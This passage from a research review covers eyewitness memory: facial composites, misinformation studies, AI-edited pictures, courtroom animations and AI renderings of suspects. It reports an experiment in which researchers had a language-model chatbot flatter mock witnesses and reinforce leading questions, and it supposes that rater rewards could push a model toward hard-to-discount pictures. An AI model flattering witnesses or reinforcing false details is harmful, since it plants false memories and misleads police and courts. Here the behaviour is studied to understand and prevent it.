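Pike, Brace and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Facial Composite Construction on Eyewitness Identification Accuracy*, also found no sign of harm after long gaps. In one experiment, people saw a live event and built an E-FIT within about 15 minutes. About five weeks later, 70% of builders and 63% of controls picked the right person. In the other experiment, which used a video and a gap of just over a week, the figures were 58% and 44%. Each comparison involved fewer than 40 people, too few to establish a benefit.

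These results don't settle whether a composite makes a witness more likely to misidentify an innocent man whom the police arrested because he looked like it. Most studies of people who built composites counted any pick from a lineup without the culprit as a mistake, and did not include anyone who resembled the composite. Three experiments varied how closely the lineup faces resembled the witness's own composite, and in all three the composite interfered with memory of the original face. The original faces were artificial too, so they may have been unusually easy to confuse with the composites. Still, if the robbery witness had helped to generate a photorealistic face, and the police then found a man who looked like it, her lineup would be more like the ones in those three experiments than the ones in the other studies.

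### Seeing another witness's composite

Researchers have studied the effect of a composite's accuracy more often in witnesses who only saw the composite than in those who made it. These experiments usually compare a misleading composite with an accurate one or with none. In two 1985 experiments by Jenkins and Davies, people watched a video of a classroom intruder or a shoplifter. Some then saw a composite with an added moustache or with curly hair instead of straight, and many of them reported the false feature when they filled in a checklist about the face. People who saw an accurate composite did not make these mistakes, but they remembered the face no better than people who saw no composite.

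The second experiment also used a twelve-person lineup that included the culprit and three people who shared the false features. Of the people who saw a misleading composite, 41% picked one of those three, and none of the other participants did. Davies and Jenkins, Gibling and Davies, and Franzen and Sporer later ran similar tests. The table combines the results for people who saw an accurate composite and people who saw none, and lists that figure first.

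| Experiment | Picked the culprit | Picked somebody who resembled the misleading composite |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkins and Davies, 1985 | 40% → 12% | 0% → 41% |
| Davies and Jenkins, 1985, second experiment | 33% → 22% | 7% → 30% |
| Gibling and Davies, 1988 | 48% → 33% | 0% → 23% |
| Franzen and Sporer, 1994, first study | 39% → 56% | 2% → 12% |
| Franzen and Sporer, 1994, second study | 49% → 50% | 5% → 13% |
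| First 1994 study, culprit absent | – | 2% → 16% |
| Second 1994 study, culprit absent | – | 12% → 40% |

Caution can't explain the last column, because a cautious witness would pick fewer people, regardless of whom they resembled. But the picks do not prove that the original memory had changed. A witness may remember a clean-shaven man, assume that the police know better and look for a moustache. An innocent man with a moustache faces the same result either way, but a warning that the composite may be wrong might help a witness who is deferring to it. Sporer and colleagues list the effect of such a warning among the open questions.

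In other experiments, more witnesses refused to choose, but no more of them picked a wrong person. In Kempen's 2009 replication, seeing a composite cut correct picks from 65% to 37%. The share who picked nobody rose from 23% to 53%, and the share who picked a wrong person stayed at about 11%. Those who saw a composite in 2005 showed the same pattern. These lineups had no face chosen to resemble the composite, so a misled witness had no obvious wrong person to pick. In 2006, Dekle tested composites made by a police detective and found no significant effect, even when one composite looked more like an innocent person in the lineup than like the culprit.

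Sporer and colleagues found ten experiments on seeing composites and decided against pooling them. Several lacked group sizes or exact percentages, and some combined people who saw an accurate composite with those who saw none. On a simple average across the experiments, seeing a misleading composite reduced correct identifications by 14 percentage points. The reviewers conclude that seeing an accurate composite either helps or has no effect, but the comparisons they describe show no clear gain.

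They also find it comforting that the harm appears to be short-lived, and possibly limited to composites seen shortly before the lineup. That is hard to reconcile with the 2005 experiment and Kempen's replication, in which people saw the composite on the first day and still made far fewer correct picks two days later. Witnesses in a publicised case may also see the picture repeatedly, which these experiments did not test. Vredeveldt and Tredoux note that the police sketches of the Unabomber and the Yorkshire Ripper seem to be better known than any photograph of either man.

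Misleading composites had less effect on people who had watched the culprit for longer or had described his face before seeing the composite. An interview that helped witnesses recall the scene also reduced errors, as did a lineup in which everyone resembled the culprit. But an earlier description protects only the features it mentions. If the robbery witness never mentioned the nose, she has no earlier record of it to compare with the picture.

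Seeing a composite may also make a witness's confidence a poorer guide to her accuracy. In the 2005 experiment, the correlation between the two was 0.59 for controls and 0.12 for people who had seen a composite. One of Franzen and Sporer's two studies found a significant correlation only among people who had seen no composite, and the other only among those who had seen an accurate one. *Advances in Facial Composite Technology, Utilizing Holistic Construction* found that building a composite did not significantly change the correlation. Among people who picked somebody from the lineup, it was 0.57 after building an EFIT-V, 0.37 after an E-FIT and 0.44 with no composite.

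### How police and courts have read the evidence

Some official advice has gone further than the research. In a 2009 draft policy for police, Wisconsin's attorney general warned that making a composite "can damage an eyewitness's ability to identify the true perpetrator". Newspapers had widely reported the 2005 experiments, and according to a 2009 law review article, a composite either replaces the original face in the witness's memory or blends with it. Students had produced several failed or partial replications by then, but these were unpublished.

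The New Jersey Supreme Court was more careful in *State v. Henderson* (2011), holding that courts could make no finding about the effect of making a composite "without more accepted research". The later pooled result supports that caution. Vredeveldt and Tredoux, who worked on the pooled analysis, still thought in 2022 that the research could not support firm policy on making or seeing composites.

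Both the Wisconsin warning and the passage from *Henderson* concern witnesses who make composites. The experiments give more reason to worry about a witness who has only seen one, particularly if it has a conspicuous, unconfirmed feature that the suspect shares. Sporer and colleagues advise the police to ask such a witness when she first saw the composite, how often she has looked at it since and which parts of it she thinks are wrong. They also suggest showing the lineup to people who did not see the crime, only some of whom have seen the composite. If those who have seen it pick out the suspect more often than those who haven't, the composite alone is enough to point to him.

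## False-memory experiments with altered images, AI images and chatbots

A composite can be wrong in many ways at once, so its effect on a witness is hard to trace. Researchers who study the misinformation effect usually plant a few false details and then check whether people report them. They have used written questions since the 1970s, and later doctored photographs, AI-edited pictures and chatbots. Planted details turn up in people's reports much more consistently than building a composite causes mistakes at a lineup.

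### The stop sign and the yield sign

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) describes an experiment whose three stages most later researchers have copied. First, 195 students watched slides of a red Datsun turning a corner and knocking down a pedestrian. About half saw the car at a stop sign and the rest saw it at a yield sign. Next, they answered 20 written questions. One asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign (or, in another version, the yield sign), and 100 of the students got the version with the wrong sign. Finally, after 20 minutes on an unrelated story, they looked at pairs of slides and chose the one in each pair that they had seen before.

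Students whose question had named the right sign chose the correct slide 75% of the time, compared with 41% for those whose question had named the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, so the misled students tended to pick the sign they had read about, rather than simply forgetting the right one and guessing.

That gap exaggerates the harm, because naming the right sign helps people remember it. A second experiment, with 90 people, included a group whose question mentioned no sign. In that group, 63% were correct, compared with 70% of those who read about the right sign and 43% of those who read about the wrong one. The false detail therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

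A third experiment, with 648 students, varied the timing. When people had read nothing about a sign, their accuracy fell to chance within two days. False information reduced accuracy more when people read it just before the test than straight after the slides, probably because people with a faded memory are less likely to notice that something contradicts it. A police witness who sees a rendering several days after a robbery is probably also less likely to notice errors in it.

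### Wrong answers and altered memories

A student who remembers the right sign may still pick the wrong one because she assumes that the questionnaire is correct, or because she thinks the researchers want that answer. Loftus, Miller and Burns tested for this at the end of their second experiment by explaining its purpose and asking people which sign they had seen and which the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 people who had read about the wrong sign and then chosen it, only two said that they had seen one sign and read about the other.

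McCloskey and Zaragoza raised a harder objection in 1985. Suppose people see slides of a man with a hammer, then read that the tool was a screwdriver. Anyone who never noticed the hammer has no memory of it to lose, and will naturally choose the screwdriver when the test offers both. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) answered this objection in *The Fate of Memory*.

Suppose 40% of people remember the hammer and the rest guess between a hammer and a screwdriver. People who read nothing false will be right 70% of the time. In the misled group, suppose half of those who don't remember the hammer remember reading about a screwdriver and choose it. Accuracy in that group drops to 55%, although nobody's memory of the hammer has changed.

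McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore asked people to choose between the hammer and a wrench, which nobody had mentioned. If the text had damaged misled people's memory of the hammer, they should still do worse on this *modified test* than people who weren't misled. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no such difference and concluded that the original memory survives.

In reply, Loftus and her co-authors argued that a test with two options can easily miss a real loss of memory. If false information made a quarter of the people who remembered the hammer forget it, the share who remember would fall from 40% to 30%. Accuracy would fall only from 70% to 65%, because half of the people who didn't remember would guess correctly. With one question per person, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

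In a 1985 student thesis, Benzing used a more sensitive test in which people divided points among several tools according to how sure they were. Misled people did worse than controls even when the suggested tool was not an option, but the effect was much smaller than on the original kind of test. Loftus and colleagues accepted that a substantial part of the usual effect may come from people who never took in the original detail.

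They also pointed to answers that mix what people saw with what they later read. In a 1977 experiment, people saw a green car drive past an accident and later read that it was blue. When asked to pick the car's colour from 30 colour strips, many chose blue or a bluish green. A rendering might similarly shift a witness's memory of a nose towards the nose in the picture without replacing the memory entirely. But people who chose bluish green may have been compromising deliberately. Loftus and her co-authors doubted this because people defended such answers with conviction.

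Later evidence suggests that both sides were partly right. *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) pooled experiments that used the modified test and found that false information can reduce accuracy even on that test. The effect tended to appear in studies where people recognised more of the original items, which makes sense because a memory has to exist before it can be damaged.

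*The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, 2026) reports an online repeat of the third 1978 experiment. Participants watched an accident created in the video game Grand Theft Auto and later read statements attributed to other witnesses. As in 1978, those who read about the wrong sign reported the right one less often. The effect was smaller but still present when the test had four options and participants had points to bet, so a wish to please the researchers cannot explain all of it. The effect disappeared when people read the false statements before watching the accident. This fits the idea that later information overwrites or blocks an earlier memory, though the researchers caution that the change of order could itself be responsible.

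McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection applies closely to AI renderings. The robbery witness never noticed the robber's nose, so the picture can't damage her memory of it, but she can still report the nose it shows. Her description of a broad nose will mislead a court whether the picture replaced a memory or filled a gap, but the remedy differs. An interviewer might recover a memory that the picture has blocked, or persuade a witness who is deferring to the picture to trust her own memory, but neither would help if she never noticed the nose.

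### Doctored photographs and plain words

Researchers have also planted memories of whole events. In 2002, Wade and colleagues showed people in New Zealand a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon with a parent. The ride had never happened, but about half came to report some memory of it, according to *The history of an idea*, a review of misinformation research by Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025). The participants also did guided imagery exercises over three interviews, so the photograph was not the only influence.

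Written accounts can be at least as effective as altered photographs at producing false memories. In 2005, Garry and Wade compared a doctored photograph with a short written account of the same false event, and the written account produced more false memories. Scoboria and colleagues later reanalysed eight studies that had tried to implant false memories in 423 people, and counted a false memory in 30% of cases overall. The rate was 46% when the suggestion included personal details and an imagination exercise but no photograph, according to Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*.

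In 2023, Murphy and colleagues showed people deepfake clips from film remakes that don't exist, such as a version of *The Shining* with Brad Pitt in Jack Nicholson's role. Around half of the nearly 440 participants misremembered the films, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*. Simple written descriptions of the fake remakes worked about as well as the clips. Believing that you once heard of a remake is very different from misremembering a robber, but the result is a reason to check a model's written narrative as carefully as its pictures.

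A picture may have more influence when it appears to prove something about the viewer. In 2009, Nash and Wade had people play a simple card game and then showed them fake footage of themselves cheating. Many came to believe they had cheated, and some signed false statements and made up details. The experiment did not measure memory directly, but the same group did so in later experiments and found that such videos can distort it too.

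Critics question how many of these implanted events are really false memories. Andrews and Brewin recoded the reports from a recent replication of a study in which researchers persuaded people that they had once been lost in a shopping mall. The original coding had put the rate of false memories at 35%, but Andrews and Brewin found that no participant had formed a fully false memory and that many had described real events or expressed serious doubt, according to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*. Wade and others replied that true and false memories are both built partly from real details. The dispute matters less for the robbery, because the witness did see a robber and the risk is misremembering his nose, jaw or scar.

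### AI-edited pictures and videos

The experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues follows the same three stages as the one with the Datsun. Its 200 participants looked at 24 pictures for two minutes, about five seconds each, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. They then saw a second set, which the researchers presented as filtered versions of the first. Depending on the group, this set contained the original pictures, AI-edited versions, five-second AI videos made from the originals, or AI videos made from the edited versions. For the groups that saw edits, the researchers had altered half of the pictures, for example by making an unsmiling bride smile or adding a military vehicle.

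Participants then answered questions about the original pictures and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Each question came with the picture, but the relevant detail was masked. The table covers the 12 pictures that had edited versions. "Unsure" answers make up the rest of the 12.

| Second set | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 2.3 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
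| AI videos of the originals | 2.8 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| AI-edited pictures | 3.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| AI videos of the edited pictures | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

People who saw videos of the edited pictures gave about twice as many wrong answers as the controls and were more confident in them. The groups did about equally well on the 12 unedited pictures, which suggests that the edits caused the difference. Turning an edited picture into a video significantly reduced correct answers but did not significantly change the number of wrong ones.

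Edits to people misled participants most often. With still pictures, wrong answers about people rose from 19% to 42%. These edits included changes to expression, ethnicity and gender, details a witness may have to describe.

The comparison with the control group probably exaggerates the harm, for the same reason as the comparison of 75% with 41% in the Datsun experiment. The controls saw the correct pictures twice, and no group saw them only once. The test also followed within minutes and asked directly about the edited details, so McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection applies. A participant who saw the wedding picture for five seconds may never have noticed whether the bride was smiling, and may have answered from the second version.

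The rise in confidence matters in court because jurors may assume that a confident witness is accurate. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite the case of Steve Titus, who was wrongly convicted of rape. The victim had little confidence when she picked him from a set of photographs, but she was much surer by the trial, after suggestive procedures and additional information from the police.

### Chatbots that interview witnesses

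Chan and colleagues tested the effect of suggestion in an interview. Their 200 participants watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a store. One group took the memory test immediately afterwards. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

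Some participants answered these questions on an online form. Others were questioned by what they believed was an AI police chatbot, which either read the questions from a script or used a language model to comment on each answer. The researchers had instructed the language model to agree with the witness and reinforce each answer. If a witness confirmed that there was a camera, the chatbot praised her attention to detail and added that the footage had probably captured the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces.

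The table shows the average share of the five false details that participants accepted.

| Questioning | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the same day, people who had talked to the generative chatbot accepted 3.4 times as many false details as the controls, who had not been questioned. A week later the ratio was 1.8, because the controls had begun to make more mistakes. The chatbot group's false memories had not faded, and the group was still more confident in them than the controls were in theirs. The scripted chatbot did not mislead people significantly more than the form did, so the generative chatbot's agreement and elaboration seem to have mattered more than talking to a machine.

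A rendering could reinforce a mistake in much the same way. If a witness says "perhaps a scar" and then sees a clear scar in a realistic picture, the picture in effect confirms her guess and adds detail about the scar's length and shape. She may not realise that the picture shows a scar only because she guessed there was one.

Chan and colleagues tested a chatbot built to ask leading questions and flatter the witness. A chatbot that asks neutral questions may instead improve memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had a chatbot ask mock witnesses a systematic series of questions to get a brief first account. These witnesses remembered more when a person interviewed them later.

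Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, compared how chatbot conversations and AI summaries affect memory. Each of their 180 participants read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI summary of the article or discussed it with a chatbot, and some versions of both the summary and the chatbot included a few false points. Participants who talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories. The misleading summary had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant according to Hedrih (2026) in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*.

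People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in what they remembered, whereas the other two AI experiments found greater confidence in false memories. The experiment with the misleading chatbot had only 36 people in each of its five groups. They read about events instead of seeing them, and took the test immediately afterward.

All three experiments on AI misinformation come from the same group at MIT, working with Loftus. Other researchers do not appear to have replicated any of them, although Wiechert's result supports the older method they rely on.

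### Forgetting which part came from the AI

The robbery witness may help to make the rendering, so she also needs to remember which details she contributed. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *The AI Memory Gap*. They asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as ocean plastic waste and write a sentence about each. People did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they were asked where each idea and sentence had come from.

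Participants made the most mistakes when they had done one step alone and the chatbot had helped with the other. If the chatbot had helped with the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both. If the person had come up with the idea and the chatbot had helped with the sentence, the odds were 86% lower. For example, if people correctly attributed 90% of the ideas they developed entirely alone, these reductions would lower their accuracy to about 31% and 56%, respectively. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

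A generated face mixes contributions in this way, because the witness might say "a thick moustache" and the model decides how it curves and where it ends. The experiment involved ideas about plastic waste, not memories of a crime or a face. Still, it suggests that a witness cannot reliably say later which details were hers, and that the police should keep her original words and every version of the picture.

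### What warnings and labels do

A warning can help even after someone has seen false information. According to a 2025 review by Loftus and colleagues, Blank and Launay pooled the experiments on such warnings in 2014 and found that the warnings cut the misinformation effect by nearly half. The results varied widely, with some warnings eliminating the effect and others doing nothing. If a warning halved the same-day gap between Chan's generative chatbot and the control group, people who used the chatbot would still accept about 24% of the false details, compared with 11% in the control group.

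Early studies found that warnings worked better when people received them before the false information. More recent results are mixed, and the benefit of an early warning seems to wear off after a long delay. Repeating the false information can also make a warning less effective. In a 2003 experiment by Eakin and colleagues, an immediate warning helped people who had met the false detail once, but not those who had met it more than once. A witness who corrects an AI image over ten rounds is also exposed repeatedly, because she sees an invented detail, such as the shape of a nose, in every round unless she asks to change it.

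Warnings that name the doubtful detail work much better than general ones. Police usually can't give a witness such a warning because they don't know which details are false. But with a rendering, they can compare the picture with her recorded statement and tell her, for example, that she never described the nose and the software invented it. This wouldn't help with her own mistakes, which are already in the statement.

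Recording the statement first may have a drawback, because people who have just recalled an event can become more susceptible to false information about it. This effect is called *retrieval-enhanced suggestibility*. Wulff, Karanian and colleagues studied whether general warnings reduce it in *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors*. In some of the composite experiments, however, describing the face first protected witnesses from another person's misleading composite. The police still need the statement, because nobody can identify added details without it, but they shouldn't assume that giving one protects a witness from false information.

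The evidence for labels is weaker. Pataranutaporn and colleagues labelled the second set of pictures as AI-enhanced, and the edits still misled people. But every group saw the label, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced the effect. "Enhanced" also suggests a better version of the same picture. With a notice that the software had made up the eyes, nose and jaw, the witness would know what to distrust.

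### Why building a composite seems to do less harm

A single planted detail reliably changes what people report, but people who build a whole face full of errors seem to do about as well at a later lineup as people who don't build one. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The table compares the experiments on these points with a case in which police show an AI rendering to the witness who described the robber.

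| | Misinformation experiment | Building a composite | AI rendering shown to its own witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | The researcher | The witness's choices and the software's limits | The model, the officer's prompt and the witness |
| Chance to reject them | Nobody asks people to look for errors | The witness changes what looks wrong | Depends on whether the police invite corrections |
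| Later test | Usually offers the planted detail as an answer | Usually a lineup with nobody chosen to resemble the composite | A lineup that may include a man arrested because he resembled the picture |
| Time from misleading material to test | Often minutes, sometimes a week | Minutes to several weeks | Often days or weeks |

The test may explain much of the gap. A lineup in which nobody resembles the composite works like McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test, because the wrong answer the witness learned is not among the options. Misinformation effects shrink on that test too. In most experiments whose lineups included people who resembled the composites, the composites did interfere with witnesses' choices. So the average harm from building a composite may be low partly because some lineups were unlikely to reveal it.

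The source of the errors probably matters as well. A researcher picks a plausible false detail that is easy to overlook and gives everyone in the group the same one. Composite errors differ between witnesses and may be obvious to the person who made them. *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?* (O'Donnell and Chan, 2025) reports Loftus's 1979 finding that people were not misled by information that blatantly contradicted what they had seen. A witness can reject a composite's beard if she clearly remembers a bare chin, but she cannot use her memory to reject a wrong nose if she never noticed the real one.

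Delay is a less likely explanation. The false details in Chan's study lasted a week, and the 1978 experiments showed effects at several intervals. But participants in composite experiments, unlike most police witnesses, usually start building the composite while they still remember the face well enough to notice mistakes.

If an officer types a witness's statement into an AI model and shows her one finished face, she receives plausible details from a source she may trust, much as in a misinformation experiment. If she can compare several faces and correct them over many rounds, the process is more like building a composite. Even then, the model starts by filling the gaps in her memory, where she is least able to correct it.

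No published experiment appears to have shown witnesses an AI rendering of their own description of a face or an event and then tested their memory. Pataranutaporn and colleagues left pictures that people edit themselves to future research, though they expect people to forget some of their own edits. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) came closer, with 12 people using AI to edit their own photographs. The participants cared more about matching how a moment had felt than about factual accuracy. They changed backgrounds freely but objected to edits that affected a person's identity. Wu and colleagues interviewed them about the experience but did not test whether the editing had changed their memories.

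## How pictures change what viewers and reviewers believe

A picture of the robbery can change how much a detective, caseworker or juror believes the witness and what sort of man they think she saw, even though they weren't there and have no memory of it to distort.

The limit on how much information a rendering can carry also sets a standard for how far it ought to change a viewer's mind. If the model made the rendering R from the statement S alone, then seeing R shouldn't change what a viewer who has already read S believes about the event E:

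$$\Pr(E \mid S, R) = \Pr(E \mid S)$$

A picture may help someone understand or remember a witness's complicated statement, but that is no reason to think the statement is true. If people who see the picture believe the witness more than people who only read her words, they are making a mistake, and an experiment could measure how large it is.

Nobody seems to have run that experiment with an AI rendering. The nearest evidence comes from studies of courtroom animations, photographs shown next to trivia claims, and AI pictures shown next to false headlines.

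### Animations in mock trials

Long before image generators existed, lawyers used computer animations to show jurors how crashes and deaths happened. *The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making* (Norris, 2014) describes a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Dunn as one of the earliest and most cited on these animations. Mock jurors had to decide whether a man who died in a fall from a building had slipped or jumped. Some learned that his body landed 5–10 feet from the building, which suggests a slip, while others learned that it landed 20–25 feet away, which suggests a jump.

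The jurors' decisions fitted the physical evidence better when a neutral animation accompanied this evidence than when they only heard about it. When each side animated its own theory, more of the decisions contradicted the physical evidence. Most people have a poor sense of how far from a wall a falling body lands, so the jurors had little to check the animations against. The robbery has no measured distance to compare with a picture, so a reviewer couldn't use one to tell a helpful rendering from a misleading one.

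In *Technology on trial*, Rempel and Burke (2023) tested an animation that was closer to an AI rendering because it illustrated one person's own account. In their study, 238 students read the transcript of an invented murder trial and heard the defendant's testimony alone, with still pictures, or with a computer animation. The other testimony supported his version of events for some students but not for others. The odds of acquittal were about five times as high with the animation (odds ratio 5.08), whether or not the other testimony supported him.

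An odds ratio of 5.08 means that if 40% of students would have acquitted him without the animation, about 77% would acquit him with it. If only 20% would have acquitted him without it, the figure would rise to about 56%. The animation only illustrated what the defendant said, so it gave the students no new evidence about the killing. By the standard above, the odds ratio should have been close to 1.

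A larger experiment found no effect. Bennett, Leibman and Fetter (1999), in *Seeing is believing; or is it?*, filmed a four-hour version of a real trial about a crash in which a 16-year-old driver pulled out in front of a pizza company's truck. Her brain injuries left her with no memory of the crash, and the only other witness was the truck's driver. An expert for the girl argued that the truck would have missed her if it had been going more slowly. He illustrated this with seven animated simulations in one version of the film, and with an aerial photograph and charts in the other. The mock jurors, 525 students, deliberated in juries of six or seven for up to two hours.

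| Average verdict | 45 juries that saw the simulations | 38 juries that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza company's share of the fault | 17.2% | 21.2% |
| State's share, for a dangerous junction | 19.0% | 16.1% |
| Girl's own share | 63.8% | 62.7% |
| Total damages | $3.64 million | $3.32 million |
| Damages awarded to the girl | $1.63 million | $1.69 million |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The girl's side wanted the simulations to shift blame onto the pizza company, but the juries that saw them blamed it slightly less. The 95% confidence interval for that change, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about 12 percentage points less blame to 4 points more, so the experiment is good evidence against a large effect in the intended direction.

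The jurors' own impressions were a poor guide to the simulations' influence. In the real case, the girl's lawyer talked to jurors afterwards and became convinced that the simulations had decided the verdict. In the experiment, 38% of those who saw the simulations agreed that they had put more of the blame on the company because of them.

Bennett and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. The simulations took up only two minutes of a four-hour trial, and later testimony may have weakened their effect. The simulations may also have been too crude to impress jurors. Or jurors may understand road accidents well enough that an expert with a photograph can explain one as clearly as a simulation can. Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson's 2006 experiments fit this last explanation, because an animation influenced mock jurors in a case about a plane crash but not in one about a car accident.

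Familiarity probably can't explain the whole difference between five times the odds of acquittal and no effect. The students in the murder case decided after a transcript and one piece of testimony, so the animation was a large part of the information they had. Norris points out that mock jurors don't have to answer for their verdicts, and that in a real trial the other side can cross-examine witnesses about an animation. A detective or caseworker who reads a statement alone, with a picture attached, is in some ways more like those students than like a jury.

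If familiarity with the kind of event matters, a generated video of a street robbery might add little to what jurors can already imagine. A generated face could have more influence, since nobody can tell what a particular man looks like from the words "heavy", "forties" and "thick moustache". But this is a guess based on experiments about crashes.

Anyone who depicts a scene must also make choices that no witness mentioned. In experiments that Norris reviews, an animation's colours, viewing angle and order of sequences could influence how people judged a case. A model that turns the robbery witness's statement into a video must set a camera position. The robber may look bigger from beside the victim than from across the street, and neither view contradicts the statement.

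A moving picture can make an event look more predictable than it was. The University of Illinois reported that, in an experiment with 117 students, the movement and timing in an animation could double *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think after an event that people should have predicted it. This would matter if a court had to decide whether a security guard should have prevented a robbery.

Written narratives may be persuasive for a related reason. In Pennington and Hastie's *story model* of jury decisions, jurors arrange the evidence into a chain of causes and fill any gaps from their own experience. Norris cites a 2005 review which found that, when the evidence pointed to guilt, jurors were more likely to convict if they read it as a story. When a language model writes up a witness's halting, disordered account, it arranges the events and fills the gaps for the reader. The reader doesn't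 notice the gaps, and may trust the account more because it is coherent.

### Photographs that prove nothing

A picture can make a claim more believable even if it isn't evidence for the claim. In 2012, Newman and colleagues asked people to judge trivia claims, such as that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. People were more likely to believe this claim if they saw it with a photograph of a bowl of macadamia nuts, which shows nothing about how the nuts evolved. The researchers call this effect *truthiness*. In a later experiment, it lasted up to two days.

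Newman and the law professor Neal Feigenson offer two explanations in *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (The Jury Expert, 2013). People may assume that a claim is true and then look for support in the photograph. For example, they might notice that the nuts look fuzzy, like peaches, although the fuzz is probably salt. The photograph may also make the claim easier to imagine, and people tend to believe things that come to mind easily. The effect was strongest for unfamiliar claims, much as the animation made a difference for a plane crash but not for a car accident.

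Both explanations apply to the generated robber. The model invented his narrowed eyes and hard mouth, but they may look like those of a man who robs people and so seem to support the witness's account. The picture also makes the robbery much easier to imagine than the words "heavy" and "perhaps a scar" do. It may be more persuasive than the bowl of nuts because it appears to show what the witness claims to have seen. But a detective has far more reason to be careful than a volunteer judging trivia, and Newman and Feigenson noted in 2013 that nobody had yet tested how these photographs affect legal judgments.

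Reviewers can't correct for the effect by asking themselves whether a picture has swayed them, because people seem to both underestimate and overestimate the influence of pictures. In Newman's experiments, many people who said the photographs had only helped them understand the claims, or hadn't influenced them at all, still showed the effect. In the road accident experiment, over a third of jurors said the simulations had an influence that didn't show up in the verdicts.

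An opponent can sometimes use a misleading picture to discredit the person who showed it. Jason Barnes, a trial consultant who responds to the article in The Jury Expert, imagines a lawsuit over a contract allegedly made by telephone. If the plaintiff's lawyer shows a stock photograph of a handshake, the defence can point out that nobody shook hands and ask what else the plaintiff has made up. But Barnes finds no good way to attack a slide that puts the defendant's photograph beside a ticked list of the alleged terms, and he would use that slide himself.

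A defence lawyer could challenge the robber's nose in the same way as the handshake, by asking the witness whether she ever described it. That should work well for a conspicuous invented detail, but the picture's general impression of a real, dangerous man would be harder to attack. Before a trial, when police are deciding whom to investigate, there may be nobody whose job is to challenge the picture.

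### Realistic pictures and false headlines

Photorealism might make all this worse. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 American adults 20 AI pictures and 20 real news photographs, all unlabelled. They had taken the AI pictures from an online community and written a false headline to match each one. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how realistic each picture was and how much evidence it gave for its headline. They then saw each picture with its headline again and rated, also from 0 to 10, how much they believed the headline.

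A picture that someone rated one point higher for realism went with 0.36 points more belief in the false headline, and one point more for strength of evidence went with 0.29 points more. If a participant rated one picture three points above another on both scales, the model would predict about two points more belief in its headline:

$$3 \times 0.36 + 3 \times 0.29 = 1.95$$

That is a large difference, but the ratings don't show that realism caused it. The same people rated the pictures and reported their beliefs, so someone who already found a headline plausible may have been more inclined to think its picture was real. The realism scale also ran from "definitely fake" to "definitely real", so it measured whether people took the picture for a genuine photograph as well as how lifelike it looked. Anyone who thinks a photograph of an event is genuine has good reason to believe the event happened.

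This reason disappears when the police openly describe a rendering as AI-generated, and only the influence of a lifelike picture remains. The experiment can't separate the two. Its result on strength of evidence is more troubling for reviewers, because a rendering always appears to support the witness's statement. The model drew the moustache because the witness mentioned one, so the picture matches her statement whether or not she was right. If raters reward pictures for looking convincing, training may also push the model towards the pictures that people find hardest to discount.

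Looking carefully at the pictures may have helped people a little. Guo and colleagues asked another 150 people to judge the headlines without rating the pictures first. Their average belief in the false headlines was 4.41, compared with 4.14 for people who had rated the pictures. Belief in the true headlines was almost the same, at 4.78 without the ratings and 4.81 with them, so rating the pictures doesn't seem to have made people more suspicious of headlines in general.

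The researchers call this finding preliminary. The difference is about a quarter of a point on an 11-point scale and barely statistically significant, and the two groups came from separate rounds of recruitment. People in the main experiment had also seen every headline once before they judged it. Repetition usually makes a claim seem truer, so the real benefit could be larger than measured. The ratings covered realism, surprise and evidence together, so it is hard to know which question helped, if any did.

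The question about evidence would suit a reviewer in the robbery case because it has a correct answer, which is that a picture a model made from the statement alone gives no evidence for the statement. A detective who had to write that down before using the picture might rely on it less, though nobody has tested this.

Corrections worked much better. When the researchers told participants which headlines were false, average belief in those headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and it fell about as far for realistic pictures as for unrealistic ones. But the researchers knew which headlines were false because they had made them up. The police didn't see the event, so, as with warnings, they can point out only the details that the model added.

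Participants who scored well on a test of analytical thinking were no better than others at telling true headlines from false ones, although those with more digital literacy were.

### Comparing a suspect with the picture

So far the viewer has only had to decide whether to believe a claim. Once the police have a suspect, someone will also compare his face with the rendering, usually already knowing why the police suspect him.

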